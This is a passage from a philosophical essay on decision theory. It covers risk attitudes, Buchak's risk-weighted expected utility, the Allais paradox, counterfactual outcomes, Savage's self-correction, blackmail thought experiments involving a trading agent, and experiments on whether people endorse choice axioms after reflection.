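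Past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever produced that success still applies. Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of gut feelings, which may have a good record of judging other people's character and still be no guide to the stock market. Even a cautious forecaster who only looks up how often similar things have happened must decide which things count as similar, and that decision relies on a belief about what produced the earlier results. If the only support for this belief is the record of the methods that led to it, we need a reason to trust that record as well, and so on without end.

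Clifton and DiGiovanni illustrate the problem with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. It has worked well so far, but so had the principle "use Occam's razor until 8 October 2007, and then stop" when Yudkowsky pointed this out around that date. Anyone who rejects the second principle because it is more complicated is already using the razor. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that reasoning has to start from some principles accepted for reasons other than their results. Someone who values past success can reply that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that trusting what has worked is as good a place to stop as any. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this unappealing, since success at past tasks isn't what anyone ultimately wants from a method. They are also unwilling to test a theory by whether its recommendations seem right.

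Some readers wondered whom the argument was aimed at. One knew of nobody, on the forum or in academic decision theory, who thought that avoiding dominated strategies was enough to tell people what to do, and added that if the mistake was so common, it should have been easy to quote someone making it. The reply was that the post had claimed only that people often *argue* for norms of rationality by appealing to dominated strategies, as they do with Dutch books, but that citations would have helped. Clifton and DiGiovanni's main target was the wider habit of asking which beliefs or decision theories "perform the best" as if it were clear what that means.

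The objection is fair about dominance, since even Gustafsson needs further principles to get from avoiding certain loss to expected utility. But people who never call dominance sufficient can still draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support. Someone who says that imprecise credences must be wrong because precise ones perform better needs to name a loss that the imprecise agent can't avoid. In the ticket example, that agent loses 20 cents only if they ignore their original plan.

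## Attitudes to risk: part of the goal or part of the rule

A money pump needs several choices in a row, and the agent who bought and sold the election ticket had no exact credences. In a simpler case, a person makes one choice, knows the exact probability of every state, and can do nothing that affects the states or is evidence about them. CDT and EDT agree in this case, but the person still has to decide how to combine an option's good possibilities with its bad ones.

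Suppose a farmer is choosing a crop. There is a 40% chance of a dry season and a 60% chance of a wet one. The figures under the two seasons are the farmer's utilities.

| | Dry (40%) | Wet (60%) | Expected utility | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Maize | 4 | 15 | 10.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Millet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

A farmer who maximises expected utility plants rice. A farmer who follows maximin plants the crop whose worst outcome is best, which is millet. A farmer who follows minimax regret works out each crop's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best crop for each season, and plants the crop whose greatest regret is smallest. Maize falls short of millet by 2 in a dry season and of rice by 5 in a wet one. Its greatest regret is therefore 5, the lowest of the three, so this farmer plants maize.

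Each rule expresses a different concern. The rice farmer cares about the average, and will risk a bad season if a good one makes up for it. The millet farmer wants a guaranteed minimum. The maize farmer wants never to end up far below what they could have had. All three have the same utilities and know the same probabilities, and each can claim to be doing well by their own aims.

A defender of expected utility may say that rice will almost certainly give more total utility over many seasons. That doesn't help a farmer who would starve after one dry season, but the defender can answer that 0 is then the wrong utility for a failed rice crop. This answer is fair, but it also shows how much the rule relies on the utilities to express everything the farmer feels about risk.

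Maximin and minimax regret ignore probabilities even when they are known, which is an obvious fault. If the chance of a dry season were one in a thousand, the maximin farmer would still plant millet and the minimax regret farmer would still plant maize. Under minimax regret, removing one option can also change the choice among the others, as it did with Verbeek's lotteries. If the shop runs out of millet, rice falls short of the best remaining crop by at most 4 and maize by at most 5, so the maize farmer switches to rice.

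The trouble arises because minimax regret ranks the crops only by their greatest shortfall, not because it takes regret into account. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, notes that minimising *expected* regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility. The expected regrets here are 2.4 for rice, 3.8 for maize and 8.4 for millet.

### Two reasons for refusing a gamble

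Economists usually explain caution by saying that somebody who prefers $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing does so because the second $50 adds less utility than the first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method allows no other explanation, because it assumes that people value lotteries at their expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first cup, but won't give up a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is large. Their reasons differ, but expected utility theory assigns them the same utilities.

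Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), take a similar example from Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler refuses to swap a book he is fond of for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him he must be averse to risk. The gambler replies that this is nonsense, because he gambles for a living, and that he has no use for a second or third copy.

Theorists who treat utility as a summary of choices aren't troubled by these examples, because the two coffee drinkers choose alike. But these theorists then can't explain a person's choice by saying it had the highest expected utility for that person. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that an adviser who uses the theory to recommend a choice also needs utilities that exist before the choice.

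People who care only about fitting behaviour face a further difficulty. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. To explain the first refusal, the value of an extra dollar has to fall by at least an eleventh each time the person becomes $210 richer. Once they were $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was before, and hardly anyone who turns down the small bet values money that way.

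### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices. Many people's answers to them conflict with expected utility theory, whatever utilities those people have. An organiser draws one of 100 tickets at random. People choose first between A and B, then, separately, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
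| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| D | $1M | $1M | $0 |

A is a certain $1M, and B is an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing. C is a 10% chance of $5M, and D is an 11% chance of $1M. Most people prefer A to B, and many of the same people prefer C to D. They don't want to risk a certain fortune, but if they will probably get nothing anyway, they may as well try for the larger prize.

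No utilities fit this pattern. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

U($1M) > 0.89 × U($1M) + 0.10 × U($5M) + 0.01 × U($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × U($1M) from both sides gives

0.11 × U($1M) > 0.10 × U($5M) + 0.01 × U($0)

If they also prefer C to D, then

0.10 × U($5M) + 0.90 × U($0) > 0.11 × U($1M) + 0.89 × U($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × U($0) from both sides gives

0.10 × U($5M) + 0.01 × U($0) > 0.11 × U($1M)

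This contradicts the earlier result.

The pattern violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom under which a person choosing between two options should ignore any states where both have the same outcome. Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference between A and B, or between C and D. On the other tickets, A is the same as D and B is the same as C. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a similar axiom by arguing that only one result of a random draw can happen, so the outcome under one result shouldn't "contaminate" a choice about another.

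That argument is strong if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the rest of the lottery. People who make the Allais choices seem to think it does, because the other 89 tickets determine whether drawing ticket 1 would mean losing a guaranteed million or only a small chance of one.

A review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the pattern irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. People who call the pattern irrational can accept that it is common. Ahmed says in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between Savage's theory and what people do may be irrelevant to what they ought to do.

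### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects expected utility theory as a general requirement. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she explains her alternative by rewriting the usual average, in which each outcome's utility is multiplied by its probability. The rewritten version starts with the utility the person is sure to get, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well.

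Her example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or do amazingly well (0.01, utility 7). The employee is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of another 1. So the start-up's expected utility is

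1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

which is slightly better than the stable job. Buchak thinks that a rational person may give these improvements more or less weight than their probabilities. A risk function, r, specifies how much. If U₁ to Uₙ are an option's utilities from worst to best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least Uᵢ, then

Risk-weighted value = U₁ + r(p₂) × (U₂ − U₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁)

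The function must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement counts for less the less likely it is, and the start-up is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10

This person takes the stable job. Someone drawn to risk might have r(p) = √p, which makes the start-up worth about 4.88.

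Now give $0 a utility of 0, $1M a utility of 1, and $5M a utility of 1 + *d*, where *d* is how much the extra $4M adds. With r(p) = p², the Allais options have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × *d* = 0.9801 + 0.01*d*
- C: 0.1² × (1 + *d*) = 0.01 + 0.01*d*
- D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

A is better than B if *d* is below 1.99, and C is better than D if *d* is above 0.21, so any *d* between 0.21 and 1.99 gives the common pattern. Under expected utility, no *d* gives it, because A is better than B only if *d* is below 0.1 and C is better than D only if *d* is above 0.1. Squaring the probabilities allows the pattern because raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% then adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

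The rule also accommodates Rabin's example. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally refuses the bet with a $100 loss and a $110 gain, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount over $3,000.

A farmer with this risk function would value rice at 7.2, maize at 7.96 and millet at 6, and would plant maize. If r gives a weight of 0 to every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts, and the farmer follows maximin. Minimax regret isn't a version of Buchak's rule. Under her rule, each option's risk-weighted value depends on that option alone, so a shortage of millet could never make the farmer switch from maize to rice.

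### Putting the concern into the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can keep their rule and change the outcomes listed in the table. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing when they could have had a million for sure. If that is a worse outcome than getting nothing after choosing C, the contradiction disappears.

It has to be much worse, though. Suppose $5M has a utility of 2, as in Buchak's usual example, and let *x* be the utility of getting nothing after passing up a certain million. A is then better than B only if

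0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × *x* < 1

which requires *x* to be below −9. The regret would have to lower this person's utility by more than nine times as much as a million dollars would raise it. If $5M is worth only 1.3, *x* still has to be below −2. Some people may dread regret that much, but ordinary disappointment isn't enough.

The exact description also matters. Someone who chooses C and draws ticket 1 would also have had a million by choosing D, and if they see the ticket they will know it. So "nothing, when I would have had a million" describes both losses. The losses differ for this person only if they care specifically about having given up a *guarantee*.

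Bradley and Stefánsson develop this idea into a theory in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015). They argue that what could have happened often affects how good the actual outcome is. For example, losing a risky job is worse for someone who turned down a secure one. They discuss a case from Peter Diamond in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either patient outright. Expected utility can't represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because an average of two utilities is never higher than both. It can represent the preference if the outcomes include whether the other patient had a fair chance.

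In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, people assign a desirability to every proposition they might consider. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened otherwise, such as "I got nothing, and I would have got a million if I had chosen differently". People with the Allais pattern or Diamond's preference can then be maximising desirability.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject two assumptions behind expected utility that they think other writers have confused with each other. One is the kind of independence that the sure-thing principle requires. The other is "ethical actualism", the view that only what actually happens matters. Broome found it hard to see how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. An agent who refuses Omega because heads didn't come up reasons similarly. But regret is an actual feeling, even if it is about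 something that never happened, so a strict actualist can count it. Actualism has more trouble with people who mind the lost guarantee, or the unfairness to Bob, whether or not anyone feels bad about it.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) take a related approach in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to lists of what would happen under every option, instead of only to what does happen. A person can then satisfy all the axioms and still seem inconsistent to an observer who records only the actual results. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki say that this resolves the Allais problem.

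All these proposals bring back the danger that a theorist could excuse any pattern of choice by relabelling outcomes. If the theorist may label each outcome with the set of options that was available, they can give a utility of 1 to everything a person chose and 0 to everything that person turned down. Everyone would then maximise utility, and so win, whatever they chose.

Broome deals with this by allowing outcomes to be distinguished only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers letting people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but requiring them to be indifferent between some of them. Either way, the theorist has to decide whether it is reasonable to mind losing a guarantee. If it is, someone can rationally prefer both A to B and C to D; otherwise, that pattern is irrational again.

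Thoma describes two other limits. Philip Pettit would distinguish outcomes only if they differ in some quality the person cares about, and only if there is evidence that they care about it besides their preferences over those outcomes. James Dreier would distinguish outcomes whenever the person actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. Because Dreier's rule makes it easy to accommodate people's preferences, it also makes it hard to criticise them.

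Pettit's limit seems the most useful of these for people who want to take ends as given, because it doesn't require a view about which concerns are reasonable. It also suggests a way to test which concern is behind a choice. Someone who chooses A over B because they dread feeling regret should be more willing to choose B if they will later forget that they could have had A. Forgetting won't make them more willing if they mind losing the guarantee itself. A theorist who invents a new concern each time the person's behaviour changes is no longer explaining the choice.

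Dividing outcomes creates another problem. The standard axioms require people to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that could never occur. If "nothing, when I could have had a million for sure" is an outcome, people need a preference about getting it in a lottery where no certain million was on offer, and it is hard to say what that preference would be about.

### Objections to the risk-weighted rule

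Buchak avoids these difficulties by leaving the outcomes as they are, but Thoma and Weisberg argue in *Risk writ large* (2017) that she can't treat sums of money as outcomes. Nobody wants money for its own sake, and a person with a million dollars may still lose their health or their friends, so even a "certain" million is a gamble over different lives.

Replacing a group of outcomes with their average doesn't change a gamble's expected utility, but replacing a group with its risk-weighted value can change the result under Buchak's rule. With r(p) = p², an equal chance of utilities 0, 1 and 2 is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The two worse outcomes, grouped together, have a risk-weighted value of 1/4. Substituting that value turns the gamble into a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore says that people should apply her rule to final outcomes,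 described in enough detail to include everything they care about.

Thoma and Weisberg do this for the Allais choices. They replace each prize with a bell-shaped range of possible lives, centred on 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They call this range charitably narrow, since it already assumes people are almost certain that an ordinary life without the million will be worse than they could expect with it. With r(p) = p², A is now worth about 0.887, which is less than B at about 0.900. C is still better than D, so the Allais pattern disappears. Changing the exponent doesn't restore it. Narrowing the range does, but only by assuming people are implausibly sure that money will improve their lives.

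Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that the bell shape is wrong. A million dollars protects people from the worst possibilities, so most of the lives it leads to are good, with a small and shrinking chance of much worse ones. Without the million, most lives are middling, with a small chance of much better ones. Using these lopsided ranges and valuing $5M at only 1.3, she recovers the Allais pattern for somewhat wider ranges than before. She admits this is speculative, because nobody knows how most people who show the pattern think about such sums.

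Her other answer is that people treat the million as a final good because that is how thought experiments work. Someone who hears about a runaway trolley isn't supposed to propose jumping onto the track. Her rule captures people's reasoning if they do see A as risk-free. If they see it as a gamble over how their lives might go, that reasoning doesn't apply, and the rule isn't at fault for recommending something else. This is a good defence of the rule as an account of why A is appealing, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants advice, because people who apply the rule properly to their whole lives may find that it recommends B.

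James Joyce, another critic, says the Allais pattern doesn't require a new rule. People mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and how a problem is described affects what they count as a loss. When they could have a million for certain, getting nothing feels like losing it. Joyce and Buchak both think it is irrational to let the point of comparison shift in this way. Buchak accepts that this explains some people's choices, but not everyone's. She cites a small study by Adam Oliver in which seven people who showed the pattern explained both of their choices. Two gave reasons like hers, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture.

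Joyce also brings back the objection about certain loss. Jacob values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him a 10-cent bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. A second bookmaker will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob considers each offer alone, the bet is worth 0.3² × $1 = 9 cents to him, so he won't buy it. He wants at least 51 cents to sell it, because he would owe $1 if the event occurred. So he refuses both offers, though accepting both would guarantee him 40 cents.

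Buchak replies that Jacob would be foolish to consider each offer alone. If he knows that the second bookmaker is waiting, he should buy the bet and sell it. If he doesn't know, he misses the 40 cents, but he never knowingly rejects free money. The reply works here, and Jacob doesn't need McClennen's kind of resolve, because once he has bought the bet, selling it is clearly better than keeping it.

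Other cases do require resolve. Suppose someone follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and gives $1M a utility of 1 and $5M a utility of 2. They prefer A to B. Before they choose, the organiser offers to tell them for free whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, they get $1M whatever they choose. If it is, they compare a certain $1M, worth 1, with a ten in eleven chance of $5M, worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, and take the gamble. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing B, so they would pay a little to avoid hearing it, much as followers of EDT paid not to see the light in Wells's game.

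With this risk function, the same thing happens for every *d* that gives the Allais pattern. The person could listen safely if they could decide on A beforehand and stick to it, but after hearing that the ticket is one of the first eleven, they would have to turn down a gamble they would by then prefer. Whether that is irrational depends again on whether a past plan has any authority. On the time-slice view, they needn't have made a mistake at any moment, even though they would rather stay ignorant than let their better-informed self choose.

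### Ends, means or constraints

Buchak describes her theory as an account of taking means to one's ends. On her view, the risk function represents how a person arranges the ways their aims might be realised, and is neither a desire nor a belief. The coffee drinkers and the farmers have to do this arranging even after they have settled how much they want each outcome. People who simply average have made this decision too, by choosing to give every improvement a weight equal to its probability.

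*What is Risk Aversion?* instead treats risk attitudes as desires about chances. Suppose Ann and Bob each value every extra dollar the same, but Ann would pay $5 for a 50% chance of $10 and Bob would pay only $3. Buchak herself describes a desire as something we try to make the world fit. Bob tries to make the world fit his caution when he turns down bets and hedges the ones he has. So Stefánsson and Bradley see no reason to deny that his attitude is a desire for his possible gains to be spread evenly.

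They argue that this account also covers more cases than Buchak's. Suppose someone will pay more to bet $10 on a fair coin than on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, without knowing which. The person is equally confident of winning either bet, so Buchak's rule gives the bets the same value. An account that allows desires about chances can explain the preference, because the person may prefer a real chance of one half to a chance that is already 1 or 0. Buchak's supporters might reply that this preference is irrational and a good theory shouldn't accommodate it.

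The two accounts differ over people who take a risk and win. If Bob's caution is a desire about chances, he can think it better to get $10 for certain than to get the same $10 from a gamble, even after the gamble has paid off. If his caution is only a way of weighing possibilities, the risk makes no difference once he has the money. Both attitudes seem possible. A parent who drives home drunk and arrives safely may feel that something bad happened anyway, because the children were in danger, while an investor who took a chance and got rich usually doesn't feel that anything bad happened.

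Caution can also work as a constraint. A farmer might refuse to plant anything that could leave the family with nothing, and choose the crop with the best average from what remains. This rules out rice, so the farmer plants maize, as the regretful and risk-weighted farmers do. But if the chance of a dry season fell to 1%, the risk-weighted farmer would switch to rice, which would be worth about 19.6 against about 14.8 for maize. The farmer with the constraint would still plant maize. If instead the millet ran out, only the regretful farmer would switch.

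If a risk attitude is an end, anyone who takes ends as given has to accept it, however extreme it is. If it is part of the rule, a theorist can ask how much weight it is reasonable to give to good and bad possibilities, but Buchak's conditions on r leave this almost entirely open. They even allow a function that gives full weight to any improvement with some chance of occurring. A forager with that function judges each option only by its best possible outcome, so he would eat a mushroom that he was 99% confident was deadly. The theory does not count this choice as irrational, and anyone who does needs a view about how much a small chance of a good meal should matter when the likely result is death.

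## Judgements about cases as evidence for a theory

Most people would call a forager irrational for eating a mushroom that he is 99% confident is deadly. Philosophers treat judgements like this, which people make before applying any theory, as evidence. If a rule permits the forager to eat the mushroom, that counts against the rule. Theorists often rely on such judgements. The flooded mine case persuades people that a rational choice need not be the best one given all the facts, the poisoned sheep case counts against looking only at the worst case, and MacAskill thinks the bomb case counts against FDT.

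### Adjusting rules and verdicts to each other

When a judgement about a case conflicts with a theory, people sometimes keep the theory and give up the judgement. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the usual method in 1955, for rules of inference. People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Rawls later used the same method in ethics and called its end point "reflective equilibrium", in which a person's principles and verdicts fit together and the person no longer wants to change either.

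Someone whose rule conflicts with their judgement about a case can give up either one, limit the rule to other cases, or redescribe the case, as defenders of expected utility do when they add regret to the outcomes. Their decision should depend on how confident they are in the rule and the judgement, and on what else they would have to change. For example, a person who drops expected utility to keep the Allais choices may have to accept that it can be rational to pay to avoid free information.

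The rules also rest on judgement. Savage supported his sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage thought hardly any other principle of choice outside logic was so easy to accept. So someone who rejects a verdict because it breaks this principle is trusting one judgement over another.

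### Savage corrects himself

*Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020) describes how Allais showed Savage the two Allais choices over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. The version Savage later published had prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, and gave only the chances and the prizes, without tickets. Savage preferred A to B and C to D, which broke one of his own axioms, so he had to choose between the axiom and his verdicts.

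He believed that anyone who has provisionally accepted a theory must study the cases in which it seems to lead them astray. In each case, they must decide by reflection whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. So he rewrote the lotteries as 100 numbered tickets and reasoned as follows:

1. If the organiser draws one of tickets 12 to 100, it makes no difference which lottery I chose.
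2. Both choices therefore depend on tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, I am choosing between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000.
3. I would rather have the $500,000.
4. So I prefer A to B, and I prefer D to C.

Savage reversed his preference between C and D and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

The third step is itself a judgement about a case. Savage couldn't keep both his first preferences without breaking the axiom, but the axiom didn't determine which one to give up. If he had preferred the gamble on tickets 1 to 11, he would have kept C and switched from A to B. Some followers of Buchak's rule would also prefer that gamble but still choose A, because they reject the second step.

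To explain how a preference can be an error, Savage described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

Dietrich and colleagues suggest that both examples involve the same psychological effect, in which a difference seems smaller when it separates two large amounts. A 90% chance of winning nothing doesn't feel much worse than an 89% chance, but a 1% chance of winning nothing feels much worse than no chance of it. They point out that Savage never explains why one comparison is correct and the other mistaken.

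The radio case has a good explanation, which is that $93.85 will buy the same things however the man saves it. The matching explanation for the lottery would be that getting nothing on ticket 1 is equally bad whatever the other tickets would have paid. People who stand by the Allais choices deny this, so Savage's example won't persuade them.

### Evidential blackmail

At other times, theorists keep their verdict about a case and reject the theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) look for a procedure that would identify the best available decision in any situation. They argue that EDT is not that procedure, partly because of a case they call Evidential Blackmail.

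An artificial agent that trades shares has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict its choices perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends the agent a message only if one of two things is true:

- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay her $100 million when it gets the message.
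- There is a scandal, and the agent won't pay.

The message explains all this and asks for the money. As in the termite letter, an agent that follows EDT pays because, given the message, paying goes with a loss of $100 million and refusing with a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein reject this reasoning because paying has no effect on whether there was a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average |
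|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets the message: −$100M | No message: −$150M | −$100.2M |
| Would refuse | No message: $0 | Gets the message: −$150M | −$0.6M |

The averages make it look obvious that the agent should refuse. Defenders of EDT can answer that among agents who have received the message, those who pay lose $50 million less than those who refuse. Ahmed groups people the same way when he argues for taking one box, so a follower of EDT who agrees that the agent should refuse has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up Ahmed's argument.

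The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT against earlier examples by arguing that agents who know themselves well enough won't usually choose an act just because it would be good news. Soares and Fallenstein say this defence doesn't apply to their example.

The verdict also raises a problem for its supporters. Their stated reason, that paying has no effect on the scandal, is the kind of reason a causal theorist gives for taking both boxes. But Soares and Fallenstein also reject CDT, partly because of another blackmail case. A researcher has written a virus that will crash the market and cost both her and the agent at least $150 million, unless the agent sends her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay. Once she has released it, CDT recommends paying. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory, because she would not have released the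 virus against an agent that refuses.

Agents who refuse do better on average, counting from before the researcher acts, and this supports both verdicts. The effects of refusing can't support both, because once the virus is out, refusing has worse effects than paying. Judging by average results is consistent and resembles the case for FDT. But Schwarz considered a very similar kind of blackmail and called the advice to refuse "insane". Both sides appeal to what seems plainly right, so it matters how many people share these judgements and whether they keep them after hearing the other side.

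### Do people accept the axioms on reflection?

Dietrich and colleagues discuss a test proposed by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, under which behaviour is rational for a person if they don't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. By this test, Savage's first answers were irrational for Savage. The same answers might still be rational for someone who heard his argument and kept the same preferences.

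In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon published an early experiment of this kind with business people. They made choices like Allais's and read arguments for both sides. He then interviewed them, and they moved towards the axiom, but he might have talked them into it during the interview. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. They gave 29 people Allais's choice problems. Those who broke the axiom then read a defence of Savage's position, and the rest read a defence of Allais's. In the second round, 17 of the 29 broke the axiom.

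In another experiment, Slovic and Tversky had people rate both arguments before choosing. Participants tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly made the choices Savage argued for. It is hard to say whether the ratings or the choices reflected their considered judgement.

The people in these experiments weren't choosing for real money, and the groups were small. In a much later repeat, 147 people were paid according to their choices. Sixty of them broke the sure-thing principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but 32 people had stopped breaking it and 33 had started. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse (preferring B to A and D to C). After the arguments, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse.

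Savage's argument persuaded many people to give up the reverse pattern, which has no obvious justification, but overall more people moved to the Allais pattern than away from it. This is some evidence that the Allais choices aren't just due to carelessness. However, the experiment was always more likely to reduce the reverse pattern, because people who already had it heard only Savage's side and nobody heard an argument for it.

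In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people about six axioms. They used coloured circles to explain each axiom as a rule, and people decided whether to let the rule determine a choice for them. Under the transitivity rule, for instance, someone who had chosen A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. To check that people weren't simply agreeing to everything, they also offered the opposite of each rule. People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. According to the online appendix, 60% of people accepted all six axioms.

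People then chose between lotteries designed to make violations likely. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, withdraw their support for the axiom, do both, or change nothing. In 47% of violations, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom. They gave up the axiom in 13%, and in just over a third they changed nothing.

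The result for the sure-thing principle was weaker. Of the people who accepted the principle and then made choices that violated it, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle, and about half did neither. This last group was not in reflective equilibrium, and it's unclear whether their verdicts count for or against the principle.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts the two kinds of experiment. In one, people consider a rule in the abstract before they choose, and in the other they hear an argument about choices they have already made. In the first, the rule may seem more attractive because people haven't yet seen what they would give up by following it. In the second, people may defend a choice because they have already made it.

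Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms. But people were clearly more willing to correct violations of an axiom than violations of its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, someone who chooses an option from three should still choose it when one of the other two is no longer available. A new online experiment with 451 people tested only this second axiom and gave the same result with smaller effects. The farmer who switched from maize to rice because the shop ran out of millet violates this axiom, so people inclined to minimise their greatest regret may want to correct themselves when they see the violation.

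Bayle and colleagues found no such effect for the independence axiom, which the Allais choices also break. They also found none for consistency, which requires someone who chooses one lottery over another to choose it again whenever the same pair comes up, or for the rule that people should prefer a lottery with better chances of the larger prizes. It is hard to believe that people have a considered objection to that last rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to notice violations of the more complicated axioms, even when someone points them out.

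So a person who keeps a choice may not have understood the case against it, and the same may be true of a person who changes one. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. They treat this as only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who revises a choice has done what Savage did.

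### Polls on Newcomb's problem

The best-known evidence on Newcomb's problem comes from polls, which record people's answers without testing whether an argument would change them. Nozick found people about evenly divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough. In a 2016 poll of *Guardian* readers, a little over half of more than 30,000 votes were for one box.

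Specialists are less evenly divided. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 61% of the 31 specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes and 26% favoured one. They may have seen something that other people miss. But people who find causal reasoning convincing may also be more likely to take up the subject. Years of using CDT could also make its verdicts feel obvious, and then specialists' answers would no longer be independent evidence for the theory.

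Nearly everyone agrees that the student with an exam to pass should study, and this is enough to reject a rule that recommends not studying. It doesn't favor CDT or EDT over the other, because both recommend studying. Case judgements are useful for excluding crude rules, but they help least where the serious theories disagree, because people's judgements tend to divide there too.

### Does fitting verdicts abandon winning?

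Clifton and DiGiovanni object to the method itself. They often hear that a way of forming beliefs or making decisions must be wrong if it leaves people unable to say whether trying to do good does any good. They think someone who judges acts by their consequences can't argue this way. Intuitions about which acts have good consequences can guide our reasoning, they say, but judging a rule by whether it recommends a particular act looks like "a rejection of consequentialism".

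Clifton and DiGiovanni apply the objection to Evidential Blackmail too. Someone may feel strongly that refusing to pay "wins", and prefer CDT to EDT for that reason, whatever they think of the ideas behind CDT. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite Oesterheld's argument that such feelings aren't an objective measure of performance. If a theorist chooses a theory because it agrees with a verdict, that agreement can't be independent evidence that the theory's followers win.

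One reply is that we can learn what we mean by "doing well" only through judgements about cases. For example, people know that the rescuer at the mine should be judged by expected survivors instead of actual ones because they look at the example and see that it would be reckless to gamble with ten lives. Counting survivors can't settle the matter, because the question is which count to use. People can also see without a theory that it is no use telling a falling person to float, and that judgement is evidence about which comparisons between outcomes matter.

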